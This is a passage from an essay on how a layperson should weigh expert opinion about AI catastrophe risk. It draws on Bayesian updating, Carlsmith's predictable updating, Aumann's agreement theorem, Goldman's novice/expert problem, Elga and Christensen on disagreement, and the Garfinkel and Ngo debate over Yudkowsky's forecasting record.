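
### Whether unheard arguments cancel out

A layperson might try to ignore the adviser's argument, reasoning that there must be counterarguments she hasn't heard either. If she knows nothing about either side, the unheard arguments do cancel out. On a subject as complicated as AI risk, she should expect clever people to have such arguments for both conclusions, whichever one is true, so their existence should leave her at 10%.

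A listener who can't predict an adviser's argument still knows that he has weighed the arguments he knows about and come to a conclusion. When Deep Blue makes an odd move, you can't dismiss it on the grounds that there may be a refutation you haven't seen, because Deep Blue has been searching for refutations too. An adviser deserves similar treatment if he has looked for the best objections to his own argument, but not if he has only collected points in its favour, however many he has found.

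Unheard counterarguments are also one reason advisers raise false alarms. In the original example, the adviser warns of catastrophe in 30% of the cases where none is coming, and in some of those cases neither he nor the layperson has noticed the flaw in his argument. The rise in her estimate from 10% to 25% already accounts for this, so if she then lowers it for counterarguments she hasn't heard, she is counting them twice.

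She should lower her estimate only if she learns something new, for example that an able critic has studied this particular argument and rejected it. If the critic rejects 60% of the adviser's false warnings and 20% of his true ones, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers her estimate from 25% back to 10%. She doesn't need to hear the critic's reasons to make this change, just as she didn't need to hear the adviser's to raise her estimate.

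## Whether to change your mind before hearing the argument

Suppose the layperson, still at 10%, agrees to spend a weekend hearing the adviser's whole case. She thinks he is equally likely to convince her, which would move her to 60%, or to disappoint her, which would move her to 5%. If she trusts the opinion she will hold on Sunday evening, she should move from 10% to 32.5%, halfway between 5% and 60%, on Friday, before she hears the argument.

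### Why today's credence is an average

A rational credence equals the average of the credences you might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each is. In the original example, the adviser warns in 360 of 1,000 situations, and a warning raises the layperson's credence in catastrophe to 25%. He stays silent in the other 640, and catastrophe is coming in only 10 of those, so silence lowers her credence to about 1.6%. Beforehand, she has a 36% chance of moving to 25% and a 64% chance of moving to 1.6%. The weighted average must be her starting credence of 10%, because warnings and silence only divide the same 100 catastrophes into two groups.

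Her figures for the weekend are inconsistent, so she has to change one of them. If she is sure of her 10%, she should put his chance of convincing her at only 1 in 11, because 1/11 × 60% + 10/11 × 5% = 10%. If she is sure that he has an even chance of convincing her, she should give up the 10%.

Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives a quick test for this kind of mistake. You should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that your credence will become x times as high. Someone at 10% should see at most a one-in-six chance of ever reaching 60%. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at one in a million should be at least 99.99% sure of never reaching even 1%, which is a bold prediction about the next few decades.

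The rule restricts the average change in your credence, but you can often predict the direction. In one of Carlsmith's examples, you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and are about to open the newspaper. You can be 99% sure that your credence will rise to 100%, but you shouldn't raise it in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

### When to distrust your future opinion

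The 32.5% figure is right only if the layperson's opinion on Sunday will be a sound response to what she has heard. Suppose the adviser is so persuasive that he would convince her half the time whether or not catastrophe was coming. Her being convinced would then be no evidence of catastrophe, just as Alexander's being convinced by the cranks was no evidence that they were right. She should therefore stay at 10% on Friday and, if she can manage it, on Sunday too. Carlsmith accepts exceptions like this. A man with a phobia of flying may know that he will think a crash far more likely once he is on the plane, but that doesn't give him a reason to think so now.

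Most advisers fall in between. Suppose this one would convince her 80% of the time if catastrophe was coming and 40% of the time if it wasn't. If she is convinced, she should raise her probability of catastrophe from 10% to about 18%, even though she may feel 60% sure on Sunday evening. If she is unconvinced, she should lower it to about 4%.

Suppose a layperson puts a claim about AI risk at 10%, but thinks she would probably be at 60% if she heard a more capable thinker argue for it. That move would be justified only if he were 13.5 times as likely to convince her if the claim was true as if it was false. Few people are that hard to fool on a subject they don't know well, so she should usually raise her estimate a little now and plan to discount any enthusiasm she feels after hearing him.

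She can also match her credence to a later opinion than the one she will hold on Sunday evening, when she will have heard only one side. If she could spend the following weekend with an able critic, the credence she expects to hold after hearing both sides is a better guide. If she expects to reach 60% after the first weekend and drop back to 15% after the second, she has little reason to go much above 15% now.

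She should also apply the rule in both directions. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more, and he thinks this commits him to trusting that self if it is less afraid. A layperson who counts every future worry as insight but dismisses reassurance as complacency will grow more worried whatever happens.

### Aumann's theorem

The adviser is a different person with information of his own, so she also needs to know how her credence should relate to his. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have a common prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal. Having a common prior means that they would hold the same credences if they had the same information.

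Common knowledge requires each person to know the other's credence, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other achieve it by telling each other their credences.

In one of Aumann's examples, two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw without being told, and both move to 1/2.

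Another of his examples shows why it isn't enough for each to know the other's figure. We can picture it as drawing a number from 1 to 4 out of a hat, where the claim is that the number is 1 or 4. Ann learns whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is 4.

| Number | Claim | Ann's credence | Bob's credence | What Ann expects Bob's to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
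| 1 | True | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | False | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | False | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | True | 50% | 100% | 67% |

Suppose the number is 1. Ann knows that Bob is at 33%, and Bob knows that Ann is at 50%, yet they can disagree because Bob thinks the number might be 3, in which case Ann couldn't tell whether he was at 33% or 100%. They reach agreement once they talk. When Bob says "33%", both of them know that the number isn't 4. If Ann still says "50%", Bob can tell that it isn't 3 either, because if it were, she would have dropped to zero. So he moves to 50% as well.

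The proof of the theorem starts with the set of all situations that fit what Ann and Bob publicly know. Ann's credence in the claim is the same number, p, in all of them, so the claim's probability across the whole set is also p. By the same reasoning, that probability equals Bob's credence, q. Under a single shared prior, the claim has only one probability across the set, so p equals q.

### Foreseeing a disagreement

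Aumann's theorem describes the end of a conversation, when nobody's opinion is still changing. Real conversations seldom get that far. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved a version that applies at any point. In his version, two people share a prior, have different private information, and reason perfectly from both. Hanson showed that the first person can't truthfully tell the second whether the second's later estimate, perhaps made after learning more, will be higher or lower than the first's current one.

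The draw from the hat shows why. When the number is 1, Ann can privately predict that Bob's estimate will be lower than hers. But if she tells him so, he realises that the number must be 1 or 2 and moves up to 50%, so her prediction fails. If the number were 3 or 4 and she told him that his estimate would be higher than hers, he would end at either 0% or 100%, depending on which number it was. Her expectation of his final estimate would then be 50%, the same as her own estimate.

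In general, Ann's estimates, Bob's estimates and Ann's forecasts of Bob's estimates all have the same average across the situations that fit the public information, as they do in the table (50%). The gaps between her forecasts and her own estimates therefore average zero. If everyone knew that none of these gaps was negative, they would all have to be zero, because there would be no negative gap to offset a positive one.

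Now suppose the layperson is at 10% and knows from the adviser's books that he will give a higher figure. If they share a prior and he knows all this about her, she should move to the figure she expects from him on average. If she thinks he is equally likely to say 40% or 80%, she should move to 60% before hearing the argument.

His exact figure and his reasons may still surprise her. She may also privately expect his figure to be higher than hers because she knows something he doesn't, as the AI company employee with the unpublished test result does. But after she has told him about it and given him her new estimate, she should expect his next figure to match hers on average.

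This requirement is very strange. In an example from Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, Alice and Bob discuss whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob says 5%, and Alice says 90%. If they meet the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob to move to 90% on average, not just to the 10% or 15% we might expect him to adopt out of respect for her. If she can't believe that he will, she shouldn't be at 90% herself.

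After hearing the adviser's warning, the layperson is at 25% and he is at 60%. She presumably doesn't expect him to come down to 25% when she tells him her figure, so either she should revise her estimate again or one of the theorem's conditions fails.

In the original example, he does not share her prior. By her figures, only a quarter of his warnings are right, yet he is 60% confident when he gives one. If he shared her prior, he would know how often such warnings are right and would be at 25% too. By staying at 25%, she implies that he overrates his own arguments. That may be true, but she needs some evidence for it, such as a record of false alarms.

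### Do the assumptions hold?

Aumann had doubts about the common prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann thought his own theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. He didn't think this evidence was conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic biases.

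Aaronson rejects the assumption of a common prior, even as an idealisation. He says a Sunday school teacher is partly giving five-year-olds their priors, rather than prompting them to update a shared prior over all possible religions. Nothing in physics, evolutionary biology or neuroscience would lead us to expect everyone to have the same prior.

People who disagree about AI risk may be starting from different precedents. One person starts from the many new technologies that people feared and then got used to, and another from what usually happens to a species when a more capable one arrives. They could read all the same papers and still end up far apart.

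In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) ask why anyone should keep a prior that they got by accident. If you discovered that a memory error had changed one of your beliefs, you would want to correct it, and the same reasoning seems to apply to whatever shaped your earliest beliefs. This is a good reason for the layperson to be willing to revise her prior. But the adviser's prior is just as accidental, so the argument gives her no reason to adopt it unless it has worked better than hers on other questions.

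Even a common prior does not guarantee agreement. According to Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Aumann's proof depends on four further assumptions. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that each updates on it correctly, that each learns only truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman shows that weakening any one of these can allow two people to share a prior, have common knowledge of each other's credences, and still disagree. In his examples, the corresponding facts all hold, including the shared prior and correct updating, but they aren't all common knowledge.

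Such a case could easily arise with AI risk. Suppose the adviser reached 60% by faultless reasoning from a prior that he and the layperson share. She can't verify this, and for all she knows he is a dogmatist who would say 60% whatever the evidence was, so she raises her estimate only to 25%. He understands why she is cautious but sees no reason to lower his own estimate, because her caution is not evidence about AI. They still disagree after learning each other's figures, though neither has made a mistake.

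This defence of disagreement seems better than the one from different priors, because it doesn't require the layperson to think her starting point is special. She only has to be unsure how good his reasoning is. But the defence gets weaker as she learns more about him. Cowen and Hanson report that if two people are nearly certain they meet the conditions, their estimates can differ only slightly.

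Another possible excuse is that talking and thinking take too long. Aaronson expected this to explain why real people fail to agree, but was surprised to find that talking is not much of an obstacle. The number of messages two people need depends on how closely they want to agree and how sure they want to be of succeeding, but not on how much each of them knows. According to Cowen and Hanson, his result means that after two ideal reasoners exchange about a thousand bits, roughly the information in a short paragraph, they have less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than 10 percentage points.

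Thinking is harder, even with the procedure Aaronson designed to let reasoners with limited computing power imitate this ideal conversation. Reaching even very rough agreement could take more than 2 to the power of 36,864 steps. He admits that the procedure is not practical, though he expects others to improve on it. The estimate they agree on is also not guaranteed to be good. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats both the efficiency of the computation and the question of when the agreed estimate is approximately correct as open problems.

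Limits on people's ability to reason matter more here than in most disputes. In Aumann's and Hanson's theorems, both people draw every conclusion that their information supports, so one can have an advantage only by knowing more. The adviser's advantage is that he sees consequences the layperson misses, but that is hardly a reason for her to ignore him. Cowen and Hanson point out that when a short-sighted witness and a sharp-eyed one disagree about a car, both should give more weight to what the sharp-eyed one saw.

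### Why people go on disagreeing

Cowen and Hanson conclude that most real disagreements are dishonest, meaning that people break standards of reasoning they hold everyone else to, not that they lie. We criticise a judge who hears a case he has an interest in, or a manager who trusts her own engineering judgement over that of better-qualified staff. Yet we tend to assume, on little evidence, that we reason better than the people who disagree with us. In one survey Cowen and Hanson cite, 94% of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

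Cowen and Hanson support this with a rough calculation. Suppose one person in ten thousand sought only the truth and had no such bias in their own favour. If two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs of these truth-seekers would have met, recognised each other and stopped disagreeing. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from some cults and groups of fans, whose agreement has another explanation.

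The diagnosis of self-flattery is plausible, but the calculation depends on honest people ending up in agreement, and Lederman's cases show that they might not. Aaronson says that before his research he might have blamed persistent disagreement on dishonesty, irrationality or indifference to the truth, and that he now faults the assumption that people share a common prior. The layperson has already admitted that the adviser reasons better than she does, so if she flatters herself, it is probably about her ability to spot his weaknesses. The adviser may also overestimate how much his reasoning is worth on a question that nobody has yet been able to check.

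### Carlsmith on predictable worry

People often become much more worried about AI when a company releases a better model, even if they expected the improvement. Carlsmith thinks this is usually a mistake, and one he has made himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that if he ever saw such systems, he would be about 92% confident that things would be fine (5 ÷ 65 ≈ 8%). But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

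He thinks the mistake comes from judging a distant event in the abstract. In his 2023 example, you are 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". You guess that you would put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so your estimate today is 18%. But if encountering a scary smart GPT-6 would actually raise your estimate to 50%, today's estimate should be 42%.

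The same reasoning applies to people who are waiting for a signal from experts. Suppose a layperson says she will put AI risk at 1% or more once a leading scientific journal publishes the case for it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that happening, she should put the risk at 0.1% or more today. An estimate of one in a million would be inconsistent with what she expects.

Some people can reasonably expect to become more worried for a while. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive. A person who thinks advanced AI is likely to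 arrive and unlikely to be disastrous is in a similar position. But your estimate in the boat rises by only two points. If it jumps to 50% when you see no sign, you have either learned something surprising about the size of the waterfall or set your first estimate too low.

Carlsmith's argument is stronger for people who expect a new model's abilities to change their minds than for people who expect an adviser's argument to do so. A model's abilities are facts about the world, whereas an adviser can be eloquent about a danger that doesn't exist. Even so, people may fear a fluent machine more because it is fluent than because it is dangerous, and nobody has a record of how well such fear predicts disasters. A layperson who expects to feel this fear should raise her estimate of the risk today only as far as she thinks the fear would be informative.

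Carlsmith also warns against using the rule to defend an old estimate. Someone who once said 0.1% and now finds 20% more reasonable may notice that such a jump was very unlikely under the rule. She doesn't need astonishing new evidence to change her estimate, because the old one may simply have been careless. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and changing it.

### Advisers who tell you what their opponents will say

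An adviser may try to control how a layperson responds to later arguments. The philosopher Endre Begby calls one such tactic evidential preemption, which takes the form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". (Zagzebski's preemption is a different idea.) For example, in 2015 the American broadcaster Bill O'Reilly told his audience that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he inherited, but that the real causes were machines and the cost of doing business.

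Begby thinks this can change what it is rational for listeners to believe, as well as what they do believe. If a layperson trusts the adviser's conclusion, she must also trust his view of the evidence as a whole, and he has told her that he knows about the objection and rejects it. Begby also argues from probability that expected evidence tends to have less effect than surprising evidence, and the adviser has led her to expect the objection. On this view, some people in cults and closed communities may have reasoned well from what their leaders told them.

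Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the forewarning itself gives you no reason to discount what you hear later. Suppose you ask a passer-by whether the US Supreme Court was right to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, and she says that others will defend the decision but that it was wrong. If you then meet someone who defends it, it would be absurd to ignore him just because she had said that people would. If a professor of constitutional law had told you the same thing, you could reasonably discount what you later heard in a bar, but that is because you already knew that the professor was an expert. The professor's forewarning would not entitle you to dismiss an equally eminent professor who disagreed.

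Butzer is right, and the rule about averages helps explain why. When the adviser tells the layperson that able critics reject his argument, she learns of their disagreement and should allow for it at once. With the earlier figures for an able critic, her estimate should fall from 25% to 10% as soon as he mentions the critics. When she later meets them and they say what he predicted, she can stay at 10%, because she has already counted their disagreement. If she had stayed at 25% when he mentioned them and then ignored them when they appeared, she would never have counted it.

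Begby's point about surprise also needs to be applied carefully. An objection counts against the adviser to the extent that it is more likely if he is wrong than if he is right. If AI companies would deny the danger whether or not it was real, their denials are weak evidence, and an adviser who points this out has helped her. But she should check that this is true of the particular critic. An executive with shares to sell might say the same thing either way, but a researcher who has publicly changed her mind several times probably would not.

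Forewarning also can't cover reasons the adviser hasn't described. If he says only "they will tell you that we can switch it off", and a critic then explains in detail why a particular company could do so, the layperson has heard something new. She can ask him whether he has an answer.

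## How a less able thinker can tell whom to trust

Suppose an adviser tells a layperson that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, and an equally eminent critic tells her that it won't. She can't settle the matter by checking their arguments, so she has to judge the two people. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Scientists have an easier task when they assess one another. A physicist can compare a colleague's claims with what she already knows about physics, but a layperson has no opinions about the subject that she trusts enough to use as a test.

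Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to judge experts in a similar way: the arguments they exchange, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments of their ability, their interests and biases, and their track records.

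### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A debate can help the layperson even if she can't tell which claims are true. If the critic answers every point the adviser makes and the adviser doesn't answer the critic's, Goldman thinks this is some sign that the critic knows more. He gives less weight to speed and polish, which a well-coached speaker can have without knowing much. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that she can learn much from unanswered points either. In disputes about climate change, people who work for industry have a smooth reply to everything, and he expects a well-prepared debater to look better than a real expert who hasn't learned to debate. On AI risk, an adviser who has no reply to "we could switch it off" probably hasn't thought hard about the subject. But people on both sides have argued in public for years and can answer most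 familiar points, so a debate will mostly help her recognize beginners.

Agreement from other experts is often better evidence, provided that they haven't copied one another. Goldman argues that a follower who would repeat whatever his leader said adds no evidence to the leader's word, although Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that the principle behind this holds in general. For AI risk, agreement can show a layperson that serious people share the adviser's worry, but when those people give widely different figures, she can't use their agreement to decide whether to put the risk at 5% or 60%.

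Credentials show that established experts think someone has mastered the methods and accepted facts of a field. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that its holder knows how engineers train AI systems, but no degree certifies that someone can predict whether those systems will destroy humanity. Levy uses Ballantyne's term "epistemic trespassing" for judging questions outside one's field of expertise. A computer scientist who forecasts how governments will respond to AI is trespassing, and so is a political scientist who forecasts what AI will be able to do. A layperson can use credentials to decide which part of an adviser's estimate to take seriously, but they rarely cover all of it.

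Long study is a similarly limited reason to trust an adviser. Goldman counts someone as an expert in a weak sense if he knows all the evidence on a question and what everyone prominent thinks of it, even if his own answers are mostly wrong. The layperson can easily confirm that her adviser is an expert in this sense while still being unable to confirm that his answers are right.

Experts' interests can strongly affect what they report. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. By analogy, the layperson should give little weight to an AI company's statement that its product is safe. But a researcher whose salary depends on public concern about AI also has an interest, and Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate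 its findings to attract funding. Even a company head who says his product could end the world may be advertising how powerful it is. A researcher who gives up valuable shares so that she can criticise her employer has shown that she is sincere, but she could still be wrong.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone in the town will know on the day itself. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. The same is true of a mechanic who keeps finding the right repair from thousands of possibilities, since nobody could do that by luck.

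Levy points out that if the new brake pads work, the customer knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. An AI adviser's record is limited in the same way. He can show that he is good at predicting which tasks AI systems will be able to do next year. But if companies take the precautions he recommends and no catastrophe follows, the layperson still won't know whether the precautions were necessary.

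In Levy's view, none of the five kinds of evidence can help a layperson in a long-running dispute unless she already trusts the right people. To use this evidence properly, she would have to know how far scientists in the field depend on one another, which incentives distort their work and which past successes are relevant, all of which take an expert to know. People on both sides of a dispute look for credentials from institutions they already trust. He adds that if track records were easy to read, people would already have used them to settle the dispute.

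This explains why the five kinds of evidence don't end disputes, but weak evidence can still be useful. Suppose the layperson starts out thinking the adviser and the critic are equally likely to be right. If she then finds three independent signs, each 1.5 times as likely to appear if the adviser is right as if the critic is, she should become about 77% confident in the adviser (1.5³ ≈ 3.4, and odds of 3.4 to 1 are 77%). Levy's objection is much stronger when the layperson starts out trusting the wrong institutions, because she will keep finding signs that favour the wrong person.

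### Why disagreement alone doesn't discredit an adviser

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen proposes a principle called Independence, under which a layperson deciding how far to trust an adviser's belief about a claim must not rely on the reasoning behind her own belief about that claim. Suppose she thinks AI probably won't cause a catastrophe and he says it will. Under Independence, she can't infer from this that he is a poor judge of AI. Otherwise she could dismiss every expert in a field simply because each one disagreed with her.

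Under Independence, the layperson can still use her own reasons to estimate the risk from AI, as long as she doesn't also use them to assess the adviser. Kelly objects that views of this kind make the original evidence irrelevant once two people have compared opinions. Christensen replies that the principle covers only one piece of evidence, the other person's disagreement. Someone who misread the original evidence has still misread it, even if she compromises afterwards.

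Some cases seem to show that the principle is too strict. Two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they have been right equally often in the past, each should take the other's answer about as seriously as their own. Now suppose one of them has done the sum on paper, repeated it on a calculator and got $43 every time. Her friend claims to have been just as careful and still says $45. Most people in her place would stick to $43, apparently because they are sure $45 is wrong.

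Christensen thinks a diner has a better reason to keep her own answer when she and a friend disagree about their shares of the bill. Two people who check a simple sum this carefully almost never get different answers, so something strange must have happened, and perhaps one of them is joking, lying or drunk. She knows that she isn't, but she can't be so sure about her friend. This reasoning doesn't depend on the answer $43, and she could have worked it out before the bill arrived. It doesn't help someone who disagrees with an adviser about AI, because nobody has a method of predicting catastrophes that is nearly as reliable as a calculator. Careful people often disagree about AI, so the layperson can't infer from a disagreement that her adviser is joking or drunk.

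An adviser's opinions on other subjects can be a fair reason to discount him. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, while the other 1%, from a hopeless publisher, are right only 1% of the time. You have good reason to think yours is reliable. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one yes-or-no question, your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. But if the two disagree on 17 unrelated questions in a row, one of them is almost certainly from the hopeless publisher. It probably isn't yours, so you can go back to trusting your almanac, even on the first question.

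A layperson can discount an adviser's views on AI if he also rejects most of what she believes about medicine, history and physics, and she has good reason to think that she isn't the unreliable one. If he seems sensible about everything else and disagrees with her only about AI, she can't discount his views.

Christensen also considers a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone without such a hat is deluded. If the layperson has to set aside every belief he disputes, she has almost nothing left with which to show that she is saner than he is. Christensen's solution is for her to move towards someone's opinion only as far as she has good independent reasons to respect it. She has no such reasons for the man in the hat, but she has several for her adviser, whom she knows to be more capable than she is. By the same rule, she should move further towards her adviser's opinion than she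 would towards an equal's.

### When no neutral ground remains

Christensen's principle leaves open how much the layperson should change her view. According to the equal weight view, which Elga defends, she should set aside her own thinking on the question and consider how likely she would have thought she was to be right if she and the adviser disagreed. Her confidence that she is right should now match that probability. If she would have expected the adviser to be right in three out of four disagreements, she should be 75% confident that he is right. With an equal, whom she would have expected to be right in half of their disagreements, the figure is 50%.

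Elga supports this with an example about horse racing. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of close races without hearing the results. Suppose whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident that she saw the finish correctly. After 20 disagreements, she will expect to have been right about 14 times and will conclude that she is the better judge. That conclusion is absurd, because she has had no results to check either friend's judgment against.

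The view does let her consider the circumstances of a disagreement. If a friend says each person's share of a modest dinner is $280, she can keep her own answer of $28, because she already knew that answers that strike her as crazy are usually wrong. A layperson can't dismiss a forecast of extinction in the same way, because she has much less experience with highly capable machines than with dinner bills.

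Intelligent people disagree about nearly every serious question, so the equal weight view seems to forbid firm opinions on any of them. Elga answers this objection with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as an equal on abortion. Elga thinks that if Ann tried to be neutral by setting all these questions aside, she would remove so much of her outlook that there would be no fact about how reliable she thought Beth was.

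People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about many related questions too. Suppose one researcher thinks that AI will soon outdo people at most work, that capable systems will resist being switched off, that companies will cut corners and that governments will act too late, and another denies all four claims. Each can point to what they see as the other's mistakes on these questions, and neither can judge how reliable the other is without relying on something they dispute. Elga accepts that in practice his view tells people to defer most to advisers who already agree with them on related matters. He says they should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, but someone who learned about AI from one group of thinkers could follow his advice and never defer to anyone outside that group.

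Christensen doubts that the common ground disappears completely. Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent and honest and has heard the arguments. He thinks the pressure to compromise weakens gradually as a disagreement widens. This seems more accurate, and it helps the layperson, who has more neutral ground than either researcher because she has few settled opinions about AI.

She still has to decide which abilities make someone a good judge of AI risk. Ann and Beth would struggle with a similar question, because Ann's opinion about what makes someone a good moral thinker is part of her moral outlook. On AI, two well-informed people have argued publicly about whether to judge a thinker by his forecasts or his ideas.

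### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a post with "Death with Dignity" in its title. In it, he said that humanity was virtually certain to die soon. Ben Garfinkel noticed that the post strongly affected readers although it contained no significant new arguments. He took this as a sign that they were following Yudkowsky's opinion rather than his reasons. Garfinkel thought the opinion was wrong and could do harm if it spread, so he wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which collects examples of dramatic and apparently overconfident claims from each stage of Yudkowsky's career.

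Yudkowsky's clearest failure was a prediction about nanotechnology, the building of things at the scale of molecules. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky believed in his late teens and early twenties that it would probably kill everyone within a decade. He founded an organisation to deal with the danger and talked about being the only person alive who could stop it. In the following years he was very confident of a "fast take-off", in which AI quickly goes from modest to overwhelming ability. Events haven't refuted that prediction, but Garfinkel says the arguments for it had large gaps at the time, and that several people found a slower take-off more plausible once others had written up the case for it.

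Garfinkel admits that his examples are cherry-picked. He had meant to claim that they were the main beliefs behind Yudkowsky's work at each stage, but he realised he couldn't defend this and didn't want to spend the time on a full count. That limits what a reader can learn from them, because a more accurate forecaster can leave more failures for a critic to find. Someone who gets 90% of 200 public predictions right leaves 20 failures, while someone who gets half of ten wrong leaves five.

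The running example shows how much such selection matters. Suppose the layperson thinks her adviser's false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, which averages to the 30% she has been using. She then learns from a critic that he once raised a false alarm about another technology. A false alarm is five times as likely if his rate is 50% than if it is 10%, so her average estimate of the rate rises to 43%, and his warning about AI now takes her from 10% to only 19%, instead of 25%. But suppose the critic left out three other technologies about which the adviser rightly stayed calm. Once she includes them, her estimate of his false-alarm rate falls to about 28%, slightly below her original 30%, and his warning takes her to 26%.

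Some readers objected that anyone's youthful opinions would look foolish, and compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few young people found an organisation because they expect the world to end, and that the old prediction closely resembles the new one. This is a good reply, because a false alarm about extinction is far more relevant to a warning of extinction than an ordinary mistake is, even if it is only one case from many years ago.

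After the discussion, Garfinkel called his essay's central claim "importantly under-supported". The claim was that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established AI safety researchers. Garfinkel had mentioned the reasons for trusting Yudkowsky but hadn't explained how to weigh them against the failures. He also said he might drop one of his examples, but he still believed that Yudkowsky's record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

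### Originality and calibration

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought the essay used the wrong test. He argued that developing new ideas is very different from forecasting the weather, and that people who try it will have mixed records. Thinkers with cleaner records, he said, mostly got them by never making big claims, often because they didn't have the early insights themselves. Ngo agreed that there was a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought deference was mainly useful for choosing which of a vast number of possible ideas to take seriously, and he would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's.

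Ngo also worried that rewarding clean records would give influence to people who say little or who report a cautious blend of other people's opinions. Everyone would then defer to people who were themselves deferring, and thinkers who took risks in public would lose their audience.

Effective altruists fund and do much of the work on AI risk, and he took their large shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade as strong evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it depends on why they moved. It counts in Yudkowsky's favour if they had examined his arguments or watched AI improve, but if many of them moved because they trusted him, as Garfinkel suspected, they were only repeating his opinion.

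Garfinkel answered that an innovative thinker's probability estimates don't automatically deserve extra weight. The first person to take seriously the theory that Covid came from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers have usually thought about their subject for longer than anyone else, but they may be attached to their theories, and they may have been early because they were overconfident. People who were persuaded later have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel's example is Holden Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed AI risk, became concerned about it, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong.

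An original thinker can be much worse calibrated than an unoriginal one. In a hypothetical case, one thinker proposes ten new ideas and is 90% confident in each, but only two are right. Another never has a new idea, but she reads all ten and gives each a 20% chance. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the original thinker gets 0.65 and the careful reader gets 0.16. The careful reader is the better source of probabilities, but she relies on the original thinker for the ideas she assesses, including the two correct ones, which nobody would have had otherwise.

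Ngo could reply that a thinker who saw one danger before everyone else is less likely to overlook the next. That is true, but it makes little difference to the layperson's estimate. On the figures in the first table of advisers, an adviser who never missed a real danger would raise her estimate to 27% instead of 25%, while one who gave fewer false alarms would raise it to 50%. Garfinkel's test is therefore the right one for revising her 10% estimate, and Ngo's is the right one for deciding whose book to read.

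### Following one strategist

People also adopt the plans of thinkers they admire. *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), by Tsvi, describes what may have gone wrong when many people did this with Yudkowsky. Tsvi considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk of extinction from AI, but suspects that because the people around Yudkowsky all deferred to him, they all put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build dangerously powerful systems.

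Tsvi recommends that people say when they are deferring. In 2016 he was working on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, and he gave people a technical explanation of why it would help with AI. He now wishes he had told them that he was working on it mainly because Yudkowsky was. They could then have examined Yudkowsky's reasons instead of facing what looked like a consensus.

In the comments, Wei Dai questions whether it made sense to defer to Yudkowsky on strategy at all. He lists several decisions he says looked like mistakes at the time, such as assuming that a small team could win a race to build AI while also working to make it safe. He thinks Yudkowsky is good at explaining the background to strategic questions, and that people wrongly concluded from this that Yudkowsky was also good at choosing a plan. Tsvi replies that the explanations are strong evidence of strategic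 skill.

Wei Dai's distinction is useful whether or not he is right about Yudkowsky. A historian can explain brilliantly why a war started and still be unfit to command an army. But nobody can rerun the past 20 years with more campaigning and less research, so neither Wei Dai nor Tsvi can show that another plan would have worked better.

### Whose ideas to examine and whose probability to adopt

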